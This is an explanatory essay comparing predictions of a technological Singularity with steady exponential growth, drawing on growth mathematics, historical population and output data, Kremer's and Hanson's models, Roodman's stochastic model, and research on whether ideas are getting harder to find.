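# Will technological progress explode into a Singularity or continue at a steady exponential pace for centuries?

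## Two predictions about technological progress

Technological progress is growth in what a society can produce from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials. In the richest countries, it has helped raise incomes at a nearly constant percentage rate for about 150 years. One prediction is that machines that can design better machines will cause an unprecedented acceleration, which its proponents call the Singularity. The other is that progress will keep compounding for centuries at a modest, constant rate, taken here to be a factor of ten every two hundred years.

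The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes both predictions seriously. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up. He expects "weak links" to slow any such acceleration. These are essential tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold back everything else.

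### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. This growth can be slow or fast, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double. The number of transistors on a computer chip also grew exponentially between 1971 and 2010, but at about 35% a year, as Jones (2022) estimates in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*.

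The steady path's growth rate is much closer to the bank account's than to the chip's. If A is the level of technology and g its growth rate, then A(t) = A(0) × e^(gt). Technology improves tenfold in 200 years on this path, so e^(200g) = 10 and g = ln(10)/200, or about 0.0115. That is 1.16% a year with yearly compounding. The doubling time is ln(2)/0.0115, or about 60 years. Someone who lives to 80 sees technology improve by a factor of about 2.5.

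In super-exponential growth the percentage rate itself keeps rising, and the curve in the end overtakes every exponential, however fast. One equation covers most of the cases that matter here:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the speed of growth, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly existing technology contributes to further progress. When p = 1, the percentage growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p is below 1, the percentage rate falls as technology improves. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which makes the growth singular.

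Suppose two worlds both start with technology at 1 and grow by 1.16% this year. The steady world keeps that rate. In the accelerating world, the growth rate rises in proportion to the level of technology, A, so that dA/dt = kA² with k = 0.0115. Integrating gives A(t) = 1/(1 − kt). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/k, after about 87 years, and A becomes infinite. By then the steady world's technology has grown by a factor of e, or 2.7.

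| Years from now | Level in the steady world | Level in the accelerating world | Growth rate in the accelerating world at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.2% a year |
| 20 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.5% a year |
| 40 | 1.58 | 1.85 | 2.1% a year |
| 60 | 2.00 | 3.23 | 3.7% a year |
| 80 | 2.51 | 12.7 | 15% a year |
| 86 | 2.69 | 101 | 116% a year |

In the accelerating world, the first doubling takes 43 years, the next 22 and the one after that 11. Each takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 87 years. The two worlds look similar for a long time, differing by only 0.7% after a decade.

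A singular curve can also rise slowly. From the same starting rate, it reaches infinity in about 174 years if p is 1.5 and about 870 years if p is 1.1. With p at 1.1, technology grows about 14-fold over the first two centuries, against tenfold on the steady path, and a historian living through it might well call the growth steady. Some super-exponential curves never reach infinity. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives the example dX/dt = (1 + log X)X, whose solution grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the solution reaches infinity in finite time.

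Economists who write about AI often use a threshold that does not depend on the shape of the growth curve. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the rate since 1900. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years and grows tenfold in under nine. Growth that stayed at 30% would be both explosive and exponential, but not singular. The accelerating world in the table crosses the 30% threshold only in its last four years.

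### How the steady path compares with measured growth

World income per person is the historical series closest to the steady path. Bolt and van Zanden, who maintain the historical national accounts that the economist Angus Maddison began, put it at $1,174 in 1820 and $14,700 in 2016, both in 2011 dollars. That is a 12.5-fold rise, or 1.3% a year. An earlier chapter by Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, gives the rise from 1820 to 2010 as tenfold, although its own table shows a thirteenfold rise, from $605 to $7,890.

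The figures for 1820 are weak. Our World in Data republishes the series in *GDP per capita* with a warning that no official statistics fully cover the components of output before 1900. But the span is so long that an error of a quarter in the 1820 figure would change the average growth rate by at most 0.15 of a percentage point.

A bigger problem is that the average hides a rising growth rate. According to Bolt and van Zanden's figures, world income per person grew by about 0.8% a year from 1820 to 1900, 1.1% from 1900 to 1960 and 2.1% from 1960 to 2000. The steady path therefore matches growth from 1900 to 1960 almost exactly, but is well below the pace since. A factor of ten in two centuries fairly describes the total increase but not the path it took, because growth sped up for much of the period. Part of that acceleration came from poor countries catching up with rich ones rather than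 from technology advancing faster.

The United States avoids this difficulty, since it has been at or near the technological frontier for most of the period. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) finds that US income per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, or about 2% a year. The rate was 1.76% before 1929 and 2.23% from then until 2007. At 2%, income grows tenfold in 116 years and 52-fold in two centuries. A passage from Jones in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) lists electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet as inventions underlying this steady growth. Inventions of that order would keep arriving if the steady path continued.

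Income per person is an imperfect measure of technology because it also rises when people spend longer at school or when more of them take jobs. Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and removes some of these effects. Jones attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s to total factor productivity, 0.5 to education and 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work. Elsewhere in the same article, he uses 1% as a rough average for productivity growth over the last half century. The steady path's 1.16% falls between his two figures, but the comparison is loose because the 1.3 is in units that credit all technical progress to labour, which give a higher number than the conventional measure.

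Recent official data do not show which prediction is right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports a 0.8% rise for US private business outside farming. The same series in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* shows 3.9% for 2021, −1.1% for 2022, 1.6% for 2023 and 1.5% for 2024. The five-year average is 1.3%, or 0.7% without 2021. Swings of this size would hide the 0.7% gap that opens between the steady and the accelerating world in their first ten years.

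| Growth rate | Per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| US income per person since 1870 | 2.0% | 116 years |
| World income per person, 1820–2016 | 1.3% | 179 years |
| Steady path | 1.16% | 200 years |
| US total factor productivity, last half century (rough) | 1.0% | 231 years |
| Gordon's forecast for US output per person | 0.9% | 257 years |

The figure of tenfold per two centuries is a benchmark, not a particular author's forecast. The closest published forecast is probably in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), where the economist Robert Gordon predicted that in the 25 to 40 years after 2007 US output per person would grow at 0.9% a year and labour productivity at 1.3%. He meant this as a gloomy forecast, after more than a century of 2% growth. Anyone who expects income to follow the steady path is therefore expecting growth in the richest countries to slow down.

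### Where the word "Singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity. The term's use for human history goes back to a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his colleague Stanisław Ulam. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Ulam recalled discussing how technology, by advancing ever faster, seemed to be bringing humanity close to "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to a forerunner of von Neumann, the historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s, Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

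Neither Ulam's report nor Adams's law depended on thinking machines. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, applied the word "Singularity" to this idea, first in print in 1983 and then in a 1993 paper for NASA that popularized the term. Vinge's central point was that humans would be unable to foresee the future once greater-than-human intelligence existed.

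In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil popularized the term "Singularity" and predicted that it would arrive in the mid-2040s. According to his "law of accelerating returns", each technology levels off in an S-curve, but new technologies replace old ones, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini describe the overall curve as constant exponential growth. In the 2001 version that Sandberg examines, the exponential rate also grows, which makes the curve super-exponential, though it still doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

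The word "Singularity" has picked up several meanings because so many authors have used it. Sandberg counts nine in the literature and finds that most usage centers on three.

- *Accelerating change* concerns the shape of a curve: technology improves at an exponential or super-exponential pace.
- *A limit to prediction* concerns the people watching: beyond some point they can no longer foresee what will happen.
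- *An intelligence explosion* concerns a mechanism: smarter systems build systems that are smarter still.

Either of these predictions could come true without the other. In a scenario that Sandberg takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, machine intelligence rises in a straight line, without accelerating. People are poor at telling apart levels of ability far below their own, so they notice little until machines reach the narrow human range, and then get a great shock as machines pass through it and keep improving. Progress could also accelerate without AI, through a growing number of human researchers.

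Both critics and believers conflate the three meanings of "Singularity". The sceptical essay *The Singularity is not coming* defines it as a loop of self-improving AI with unpredictable consequences, due within decades because of the "exponential" progress of science. This definition combines all three meanings, but evidence against one would not refute the others.

A more basic confusion is to treat the Singularity as a literal infinity. In *When will the technological singularity occur* (2013), the physicist Christopher Baird defines it as an event in which advances in technology "become essentially infinite" and concludes that it will never happen. Felten, at Princeton CITP, also sees no theoretical basis for a literal singularity, but he treats this as the start of the discussion. Both are right about infinity, but Sandberg finds few authors, if any, who think infinite progress is plausible,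 so the argument rebuts a view that hardly anyone holds.

Some growth theorists reject any model whose equations run to infinity, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold forever to be useful. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take these as marking where the theory stops applying. Similarly, a growth model with p above 1 might describe several decades correctly and then fail as some limit takes hold. Sandberg's view seems better, and it raises the more practical question of how far growth would accelerate before reaching that limit. Most people would count a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year as a Singularity, even without an infinity.

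### Which quantity is supposed to explode

Forecasts of "technological progress" may refer to the capability of AI systems, total factor productivity (the economist's sense of technology), income per person, or total output. Any one of these can rise sharply while another barely changes.

Computing has shown that a technology can improve much faster than the economy grows. Jones points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. The number of transistors on a chip grew at 35% a year while US productivity grew at about 1%. AI could likewise improve very quickly while the economy still grows by 2% a year. A computer scientist who foresees an intelligence explosion and an economist who foresees ordinary growth may therefore not be contradicting each other, at least for a while.

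Total output can also diverge from income per person, which depends on how many people share the output. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines become able to substitute for human workers. Output then grows at least ten times as fast as now and doubles within months. Machine minds can be manufactured on demand, so their number rises quickly towards the limits of available resources, and consumption per mind tends to fall. Whether humans would be richer depends on whether they keep their share of the capital.

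### Other possible outcomes

Explosion and steady growth do not exhaust the possibilities.

Growth could jump once to a faster rate and then stay there. Hanson reads economic history as a series of such jumps, from hunting to farming to industry, each followed by a long period of growth at a roughly constant rate. Another jump would feel like a Singularity to people living through it, but growth would then continue exponentially at the new rate.

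Growth could also become linear, adding the same amount each year, so that the percentage rate falls towards zero. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed something similar for science. According to Sandberg, Rescher held that the number of first-rate findings rises only with the logarithm of total effort, so exponentially growing effort produces them at a constant rate.

An even slower outcome is stagnation, which could happen in at least two ways. The stock of useful facts about nature may be finite. Knowledge would then follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears its limit. The world may also run short of researchers. Growth models usually assume a constant or growing population, but AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* cites Jones's warning that if population shrinks instead, living standards may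 stagnate.

Last, growth could reverse. In a model of cities that Sandberg reviews, larger cities are disproportionately more inventive, so growth follows a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date. Resources run short before that date, and the city collapses unless an innovation lifts the constraint. Each such innovation starts another round of growth that leads to another crisis, and the crises come at ever shorter intervals. The same equation can therefore lead to collapse or explosion, depending on whether the next innovation arrives in time.

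## The record of the past twelve thousand years

Growth of 1% or 2% a year is recent. For most of the past twelve thousand years, the world's population took many centuries to double, but it more than doubled between 1950 and 1990. Many arguments for a Singularity start from this acceleration, because the simplest curve through the data reaches infinity in the first half of the twenty-first century.

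### The doomsday equation

The best-known such curve is the work of three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this equation to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero, and N becomes infinite, when t is 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, and the curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%.

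Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that a larger human population should grow faster, because people can communicate and so cooperate better against nature, whereas biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth because animals compete for food. Since the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the years left before the singularity halve. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling should have taken about 33. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the implied doubling time at five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

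The exact date was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The engineers also did not expect an infinite population. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just over two children. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) takes this as evidence that von Foerster expected some limit to take hold well before the singularity.

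The table compares the equation with population estimates. The estimates up to 1990 are from the economist Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The 2024 figure is from the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), and the 2026 figure is a UN projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Middle of year | Equation (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
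| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | about 475 | 8.3 |

For thirty years after the paper appeared, the world had slightly more people than the equation predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation started to become less accurate only around 1993. When the predicted date came, world population was growing at about 0.8% a year. At that rate, it would take more than 80 years to double.

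### More people, more ideas, more food

The engineers had a curve but only a loose account of what produced it. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism, which has three parts.

The first part is farming on a fixed amount of land. Output is Y = A × P^a, where A is technology and P is population. The exponent a is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A × P^(a−1), which falls as the population rises.

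Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. A better plough makes people richer for a while, but more of their children survive, and the growing population divides the harvest until income falls back to subsistence. In the long run, better technology therefore increases population but not income per person. If a is two thirds, doubling A eventually allows eight times the population.

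Ideas close the loop. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and once an invention exists everyone can use it. A population twice as large therefore makes twice as many inventions, and technology improves at the rate gP, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the three parts together gives:

growth rate of population = gP / (1 − a)

The population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. This is the equation for singular growth from the previous section, with population in place of technology and a growth exponent of 2. The fitted exponent of 0.99 in the doomsday equation corresponds to a growth exponent of almost exactly 2.

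Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back to one million BC. Population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. Across the whole series, an extra billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher.

A rising curve alone cannot show that people cause ideas, so he also looked for places where population and technology might not have risen together. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. By 1500 the larger regions had more advanced technology, as we would expect if population drives invention.

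| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Tasmanians lacked fire-making, boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the five regions would rank in technology by order of size only once in 120 times by chance. The match is good evidence that isolation and small populations slow invention, but weaker evidence for the exact equation, which gives the Americas a density of 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. With only five regions, which also differ in climate, crops and animals, we cannot tell how strong the effect is.

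### Why the feedback broke

The equation fails once technology improves faster than people can have children, and income per person starts to rise above subsistence. At first higher incomes mean more surviving children. Beyond a certain income the effect reverses, and couples choose smaller families because their time is more valuable and their children need longer schooling. Kremer built this reversal into the fuller version of his model, in which prosperity slows population growth without famine or environmental collapse.

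World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, by which time fertility was already low in the richest countries. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that this slowdown in population growth cancelled a singularity. Until about 1960, the doubling time of the world economy had been shrinking on a path that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century, but then it stopped shrinking. In his explanation, wealth used to support more people, some of whom became inventors, but it now goes into machines such as tractors, which don't invent anything. He suggests that AI could restore the link between wealth and invention by letting money buy AI systems that do research.

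The slowdown coincided with falling birth rates, but they may not fully explain it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth fell far behind its earlier trend during the twentieth century, but leaves open whether population size or the size of the economy had driven the earlier acceleration. If population size drove it, the slowdown should last as long as birth rates stay low. If the size of the economy drove it, falling birth rates alone do not explain why growth stopped accelerating, since output has continued to rise.

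### A curve with a bend at each end

Population may have followed the hyperbola for a much shorter time than the engineers thought. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) repeated their analysis with data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found four periods of population growth.

- *10,000 to 3000 BC.* Growth was roughly exponential, with the population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. (The abstract misprints this as 2,080.) That is a doubling time of about 1,900 years.
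- *3000 BC to about 1700.* Growth became super-exponential, but only gently. The curve for this period reaches infinity in the year 3130.
- *About 1700 to 2000.* The number of people added each year quadrupled at the crossover, which the fit places in 1693. Growth then followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030.
- *Since 2000.* Population has fallen below the hyperbola.

Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, given their equation and the evidence of his time. But if Yakovenko is right, the date comes mostly from the last three hundred years of data, even though it seems to follow from data going back to antiquity. Someone who fitted a curve to everything known in 1700 would then have placed the singularity eleven centuries later than someone who fitted one in 2000.

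Yakovenko attributes the break around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. But coal mattered little to the world economy before the nineteenth century, so it can hardly have started an acceleration in 1693. Potatoes and maize from the Americas are a more likely cause of the early acceleration, since they let the same fields in Europe and Asia feed more people.

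His forecast is bolder than his account of the past. He keeps the curve from reaching infinity by borrowing a formula from quantum physics that turns the singularity into a peak. This gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's figure for the middle of 2026 is already higher than that maximum, although the World Bank series he fitted runs slightly lower. The formula also makes the population fall as fast as it rose, for no demographic reason.

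### A series of growth modes

If growth changed course in 1700, it may never have followed a single curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) gives dates and speeds for the series of jumps described earlier, and calls each period between jumps a mode. A new mode can start small. Early farmers were a tiny share of a population made up mostly of hunters, but their numbers grew much faster, and eventually the whole world grew at their rate.

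His data are estimates of world output over two million years. A sum of four exponentials fits them with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

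Hanson suspects that the unnamed mode only reflects a gradual transition from farming to industry. He therefore prefers a model with three modes, in which old and new sectors can either replace or assist each other. In this model, output doubles every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, and the economy would slowly approach the industrial rate during the twenty-first century. It has not done so yet, as world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

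In Hanson's preferred model, each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. A similar jump from industry to the next mode would bring a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson assumes that industry will last through as many doublings as earlier modes did. One way of counting those doublings dates the jump to 2067 or 2075, based on the two earlier economic modes, or to 2120, based on the growth of animal brains before humans. Another way gives 1976 or 1996, and both years passed without such a jump.

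Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted in 1900. The version with four exponentials gave 35-fold growth in world output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version gave only 22-fold, mainly because it placed the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. The four-exponential version's close match is evidence about growth within a mode that had already begun. Nobody can test the forecast of a new mode in the same way, and it rests on only two earlier economic transitions. Hanson makes that forecast conditional on a faster mode being possible.

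### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve can't account for the fall of Rome or the Black Death, and it can't show whether the Industrial Revolution was a break in the pattern or a run of good luck. David Roodman tried to answer this question in a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when some 4 million people lived on about $400 each a year, to 2019. In his model, the expected growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks continually push output up or down. The shocks have lasting effects because a century of good luck leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster.

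Roodman estimated from the data how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. He found a growth exponent for output of about 1.55, well above the value of 1 that means exponential growth. AI Impacts gives a similar range, 1.5 to 1.75. With an exponent of 1.5, an economy currently growing by 1% a year would reach infinity in 200 years.

He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories starting in 10,000 BC. The median date at which output became infinite was 1527. When he started from the actual economy of 2019 instead, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make the explosion only a possibility, but the chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10^69.

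These odds depend on the model, which Roodman also tested. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and generated many paths forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. By itself, this would make the early Industrial Revolution a one-in-twenty event. But when he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, output was above the 90th percentile both times, even though the data now included the earlier growth. If the model were correct, output would be that high on all three dates only once in a thousand times, so nineteenth-century growth looks like a real break from the earlier pattern.

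Since 1990 the model's errors have gone the other way, with growth slower and steadier than it predicts. The range of 16 years around 2047 does not account for this. Even someone who expects the old pattern to return should probably put the date later than 2047.

Roodman concludes that the human economy is unstable, but he does not treat 2047 as a forecast. In a richer version of the model, where economic activity uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses. The acceleration before the peak looks much the same in both versions, so we cannot tell from the historical record which one applies.

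### How much of the record is guesswork

All of these studies depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago, and so do studies of output. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson adapted, could use Angus Maddison's income figures only from 1820 onwards and inferred earlier incomes from the rate of population growth. Estimates of world output before 1800 therefore mostly reflect estimates of population, so agreement between the two adds little evidence.

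Garfinkel (2020) criticises the data most thoroughly, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The main source for later dates is an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly defended their numbers: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

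Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a single transition from farming to industry explains the data at least as well. His regression on population up to 1700 gave a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.5 for the growth exponent, which excludes Kremer's value of 2 but includes 1. He also argues that Kremer gives inventors too much credit, because early growth owed much to clearing land and to the spread of crops and animals.

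The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the discussion below Garfinkel's essay that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have increased 13,000-fold before the year 1, but Kremer's figures show an increase of only about 40-fold. Christiano conceded that this reasoning is fragile. If population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase before the year 1, which is far more plausible. A large error in a single ancient figure could therefore remove most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

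Roodman replied that Garfinkel's threshold, an exponent of 2, was too high. Any exponent above 1 makes growth become infinite, and much of the range from 0.8 to 1.5 lies above 1. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but a range that includes both exponential and singular growth does not support either. He also agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

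In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out that even if history consists of separate growth modes, another, faster one could follow, and that Hanson's extrapolation also leads to a dramatic acceleration within about a century. He admits that there is no strong reason to expect new modes to arrive on a regular schedule, and that his case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker without a continuous acceleration behind it. His assessment seems fair, since Garfinkel's criticism undermines the idea that growth has followed one law since the Stone Age but leaves at least one large jump in the growth rate that nobody disputes.

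### Extending the curve into the future

The record rules out one strong version of the steady view, that slow exponential growth is the natural condition of human societies. World output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019. If it had grown tenfold every two centuries, that rise would have taken only about 930 years. Growth must have been far slower for most of history, so anyone who expects a constant rate for centuries to come is relying on the modern period alone.

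Extrapolating the whole record is no safer, because very different futures fit the same past. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw et al. (2026) fit a curve from ecology to the period of slowing growth and project a peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. Yakovenko projects a peak 2 billion below the UN's and more than fifty years earlier. These three projections start from nearly the same modern data but differ because they rest on different assumptions about what happens next. The doomsday equation had the same weakness, since it described births well for decades but had no term for people choosing to have fewer children.

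Incomes hardly changed before 1800, so between the years 1 and 1600 world output must have grown at about the same rate as population, 0.07% a year. From 2000 to 2019 it grew at about 3.7% a year, some fifty times as fast. That increase took about four centuries. Reaching 30% a year, the rate that defines explosive growth, would require only a further eightfold increase, but most forecasts of a Singularity allow just a few decades for it.

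## Why growth has been steady since the nineteenth century

The best evidence for the steady path is that American income per person has kept close to its 2% trend since 1870, even as inventions from electricity to the internet transformed daily life. Jones adds that machines have been taking over human tasks throughout those 150 years without any speed-up in growth. Extending the 1870–1929 growth rate to 2007 gives an estimate of income only 30% too low, over a period in which income rose more than fivefold.

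Nothing in economics makes 2% a natural growth rate, so its persistence needs an explanation. The leading explanation weakens the case for continued steady growth. It holds that growth stayed steady only because research expanded much faster than technology improved, and that this expansion can't continue with human researchers alone.

### An equation for new ideas

The explanation starts from a difference between ideas and objects. A million workers who each need a computer need a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and the stock depends on how many people are looking for new ones. In 1995 Jones put this into an equation:

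dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it each year.
- *L* is research effort, usually the number of researchers. For a country at the frontier this should include researchers abroad, since ideas cross borders.
- *δ* is a constant that sets how productive research is at the start.
- *λ* allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries at a given moment. If it is below 1, some of them discover the same things.
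- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as technology improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g = δ L^λ A^(−β). As A rises, the last term pulls the growth rate down, and only a rise in L can hold it up. The rate stays constant when the two effects cancel, which happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. In the long run, then:

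growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

The ratio λ/β, called r, is the returns to research effort. It is the percentage by which technology improves when cumulative research effort rises by one percent.

With L held fixed, this is the growth equation from the first section, with a growth exponent p of 1 − β. Any β above zero puts p below 1, so growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays constant. Economists call such models "semi-endogenous" because they explain growth through research but take population growth as given, and in the long run research can grow only as fast as the population. In earlier "fully endogenous" models, including the one for which Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize, β was zero. A constant number of researchers could then keep growth going forever, and a rising number would make it accelerate.

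### How much harder ideas have become

We can test which kind of model is right by checking whether growth rose in periods when research effort rose. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* for the whole US economy and for a range of industries, products and firms. They measured research effort as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number, and it would stay constant if β were zero.

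Research productivity fell in almost every area studied. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. For new drugs, research productivity fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. The effective number of researchers in the whole economy has risen 23-fold since 1930, according to the essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, while economic growth has held steady or slowed.

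| Field | Estimate of β, if λ = 1 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| Whole US economy | 3 | 1/3 |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | about 0.15 |

Chips have the lowest β in the table, even though they are the standard example of falling research productivity, because the extra research produced so much progress. Between 1971 and 2010, research effort rose 18-fold and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, a millionfold increase. In the whole economy, effort rose 23-fold while technology rose roughly threefold. So r varies enormously between fields, and the figure for the whole economy is a poor guide to any one of them, including AI software.

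Research productivity may be falling because of faulty institutions rather than a shortage of easy discoveries. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating. Diminishing returns to fuel are one possible cause, but a fault in the car would look the same to the driver. Measured research productivity also falls if scientists spend more time on grant applications, or if firms do more research to get round each other's patents. The cause matters for future growth because people can repair institutions, unlike a shortage of easy discoveries. But the decline appears in chips, crops and medicine, which have very different institutions, so it is hard to blame any single fault for all of it.

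### Where the 2% came from

If ideas get harder to find, something else has to increase to keep growth steady. Jones divides US growth of 2% a year since the 1950s into its sources. Longer schooling and a larger share of people in work account for 0.7 of a percentage point, which leaves 1.3 for total factor productivity. He attributes 0.3 of this to better use of talent, mainly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, 0.7 to a rising share of people doing research, and 0.3 to population growth. He calls the calculation "back of the envelope", and the split between the last two depends on his choice of one third for the returns to research.

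Of these sources, only population growth could in principle continue forever. Americans born in the 1880s spent about seven years in school and those born in the 1970s almost fourteen, but later cohorts have not gone beyond that. The share of people in research can't exceed 100%, and the allocation of talent can't improve once everyone is in the job that suits them best. Once the other sources level off, a population growing by 1% a year would raise income by only about 0.3% a year, so income would take about 770 years to grow tenfold.

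If β is 3, momentum from past growth would not delay the slowdown for long. An economy growing at 2% with a long-run rate of 1% would slow to 1.5% in 14 years. With the β of 0.2 found for chips, the same slowdown would take two centuries.

This account also makes the steadiness of growth look partly like luck, because the theory doesn't explain why schooling, women's entry into the workforce and the growth of research should together have contributed about the same amount to growth in each generation. Jones suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may be "what *kept* growth from slowing". If so, the trend stayed flat because new technologies repeatedly prevented a slowdown, and AI could be the next to do so.

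### A thousandfold more research

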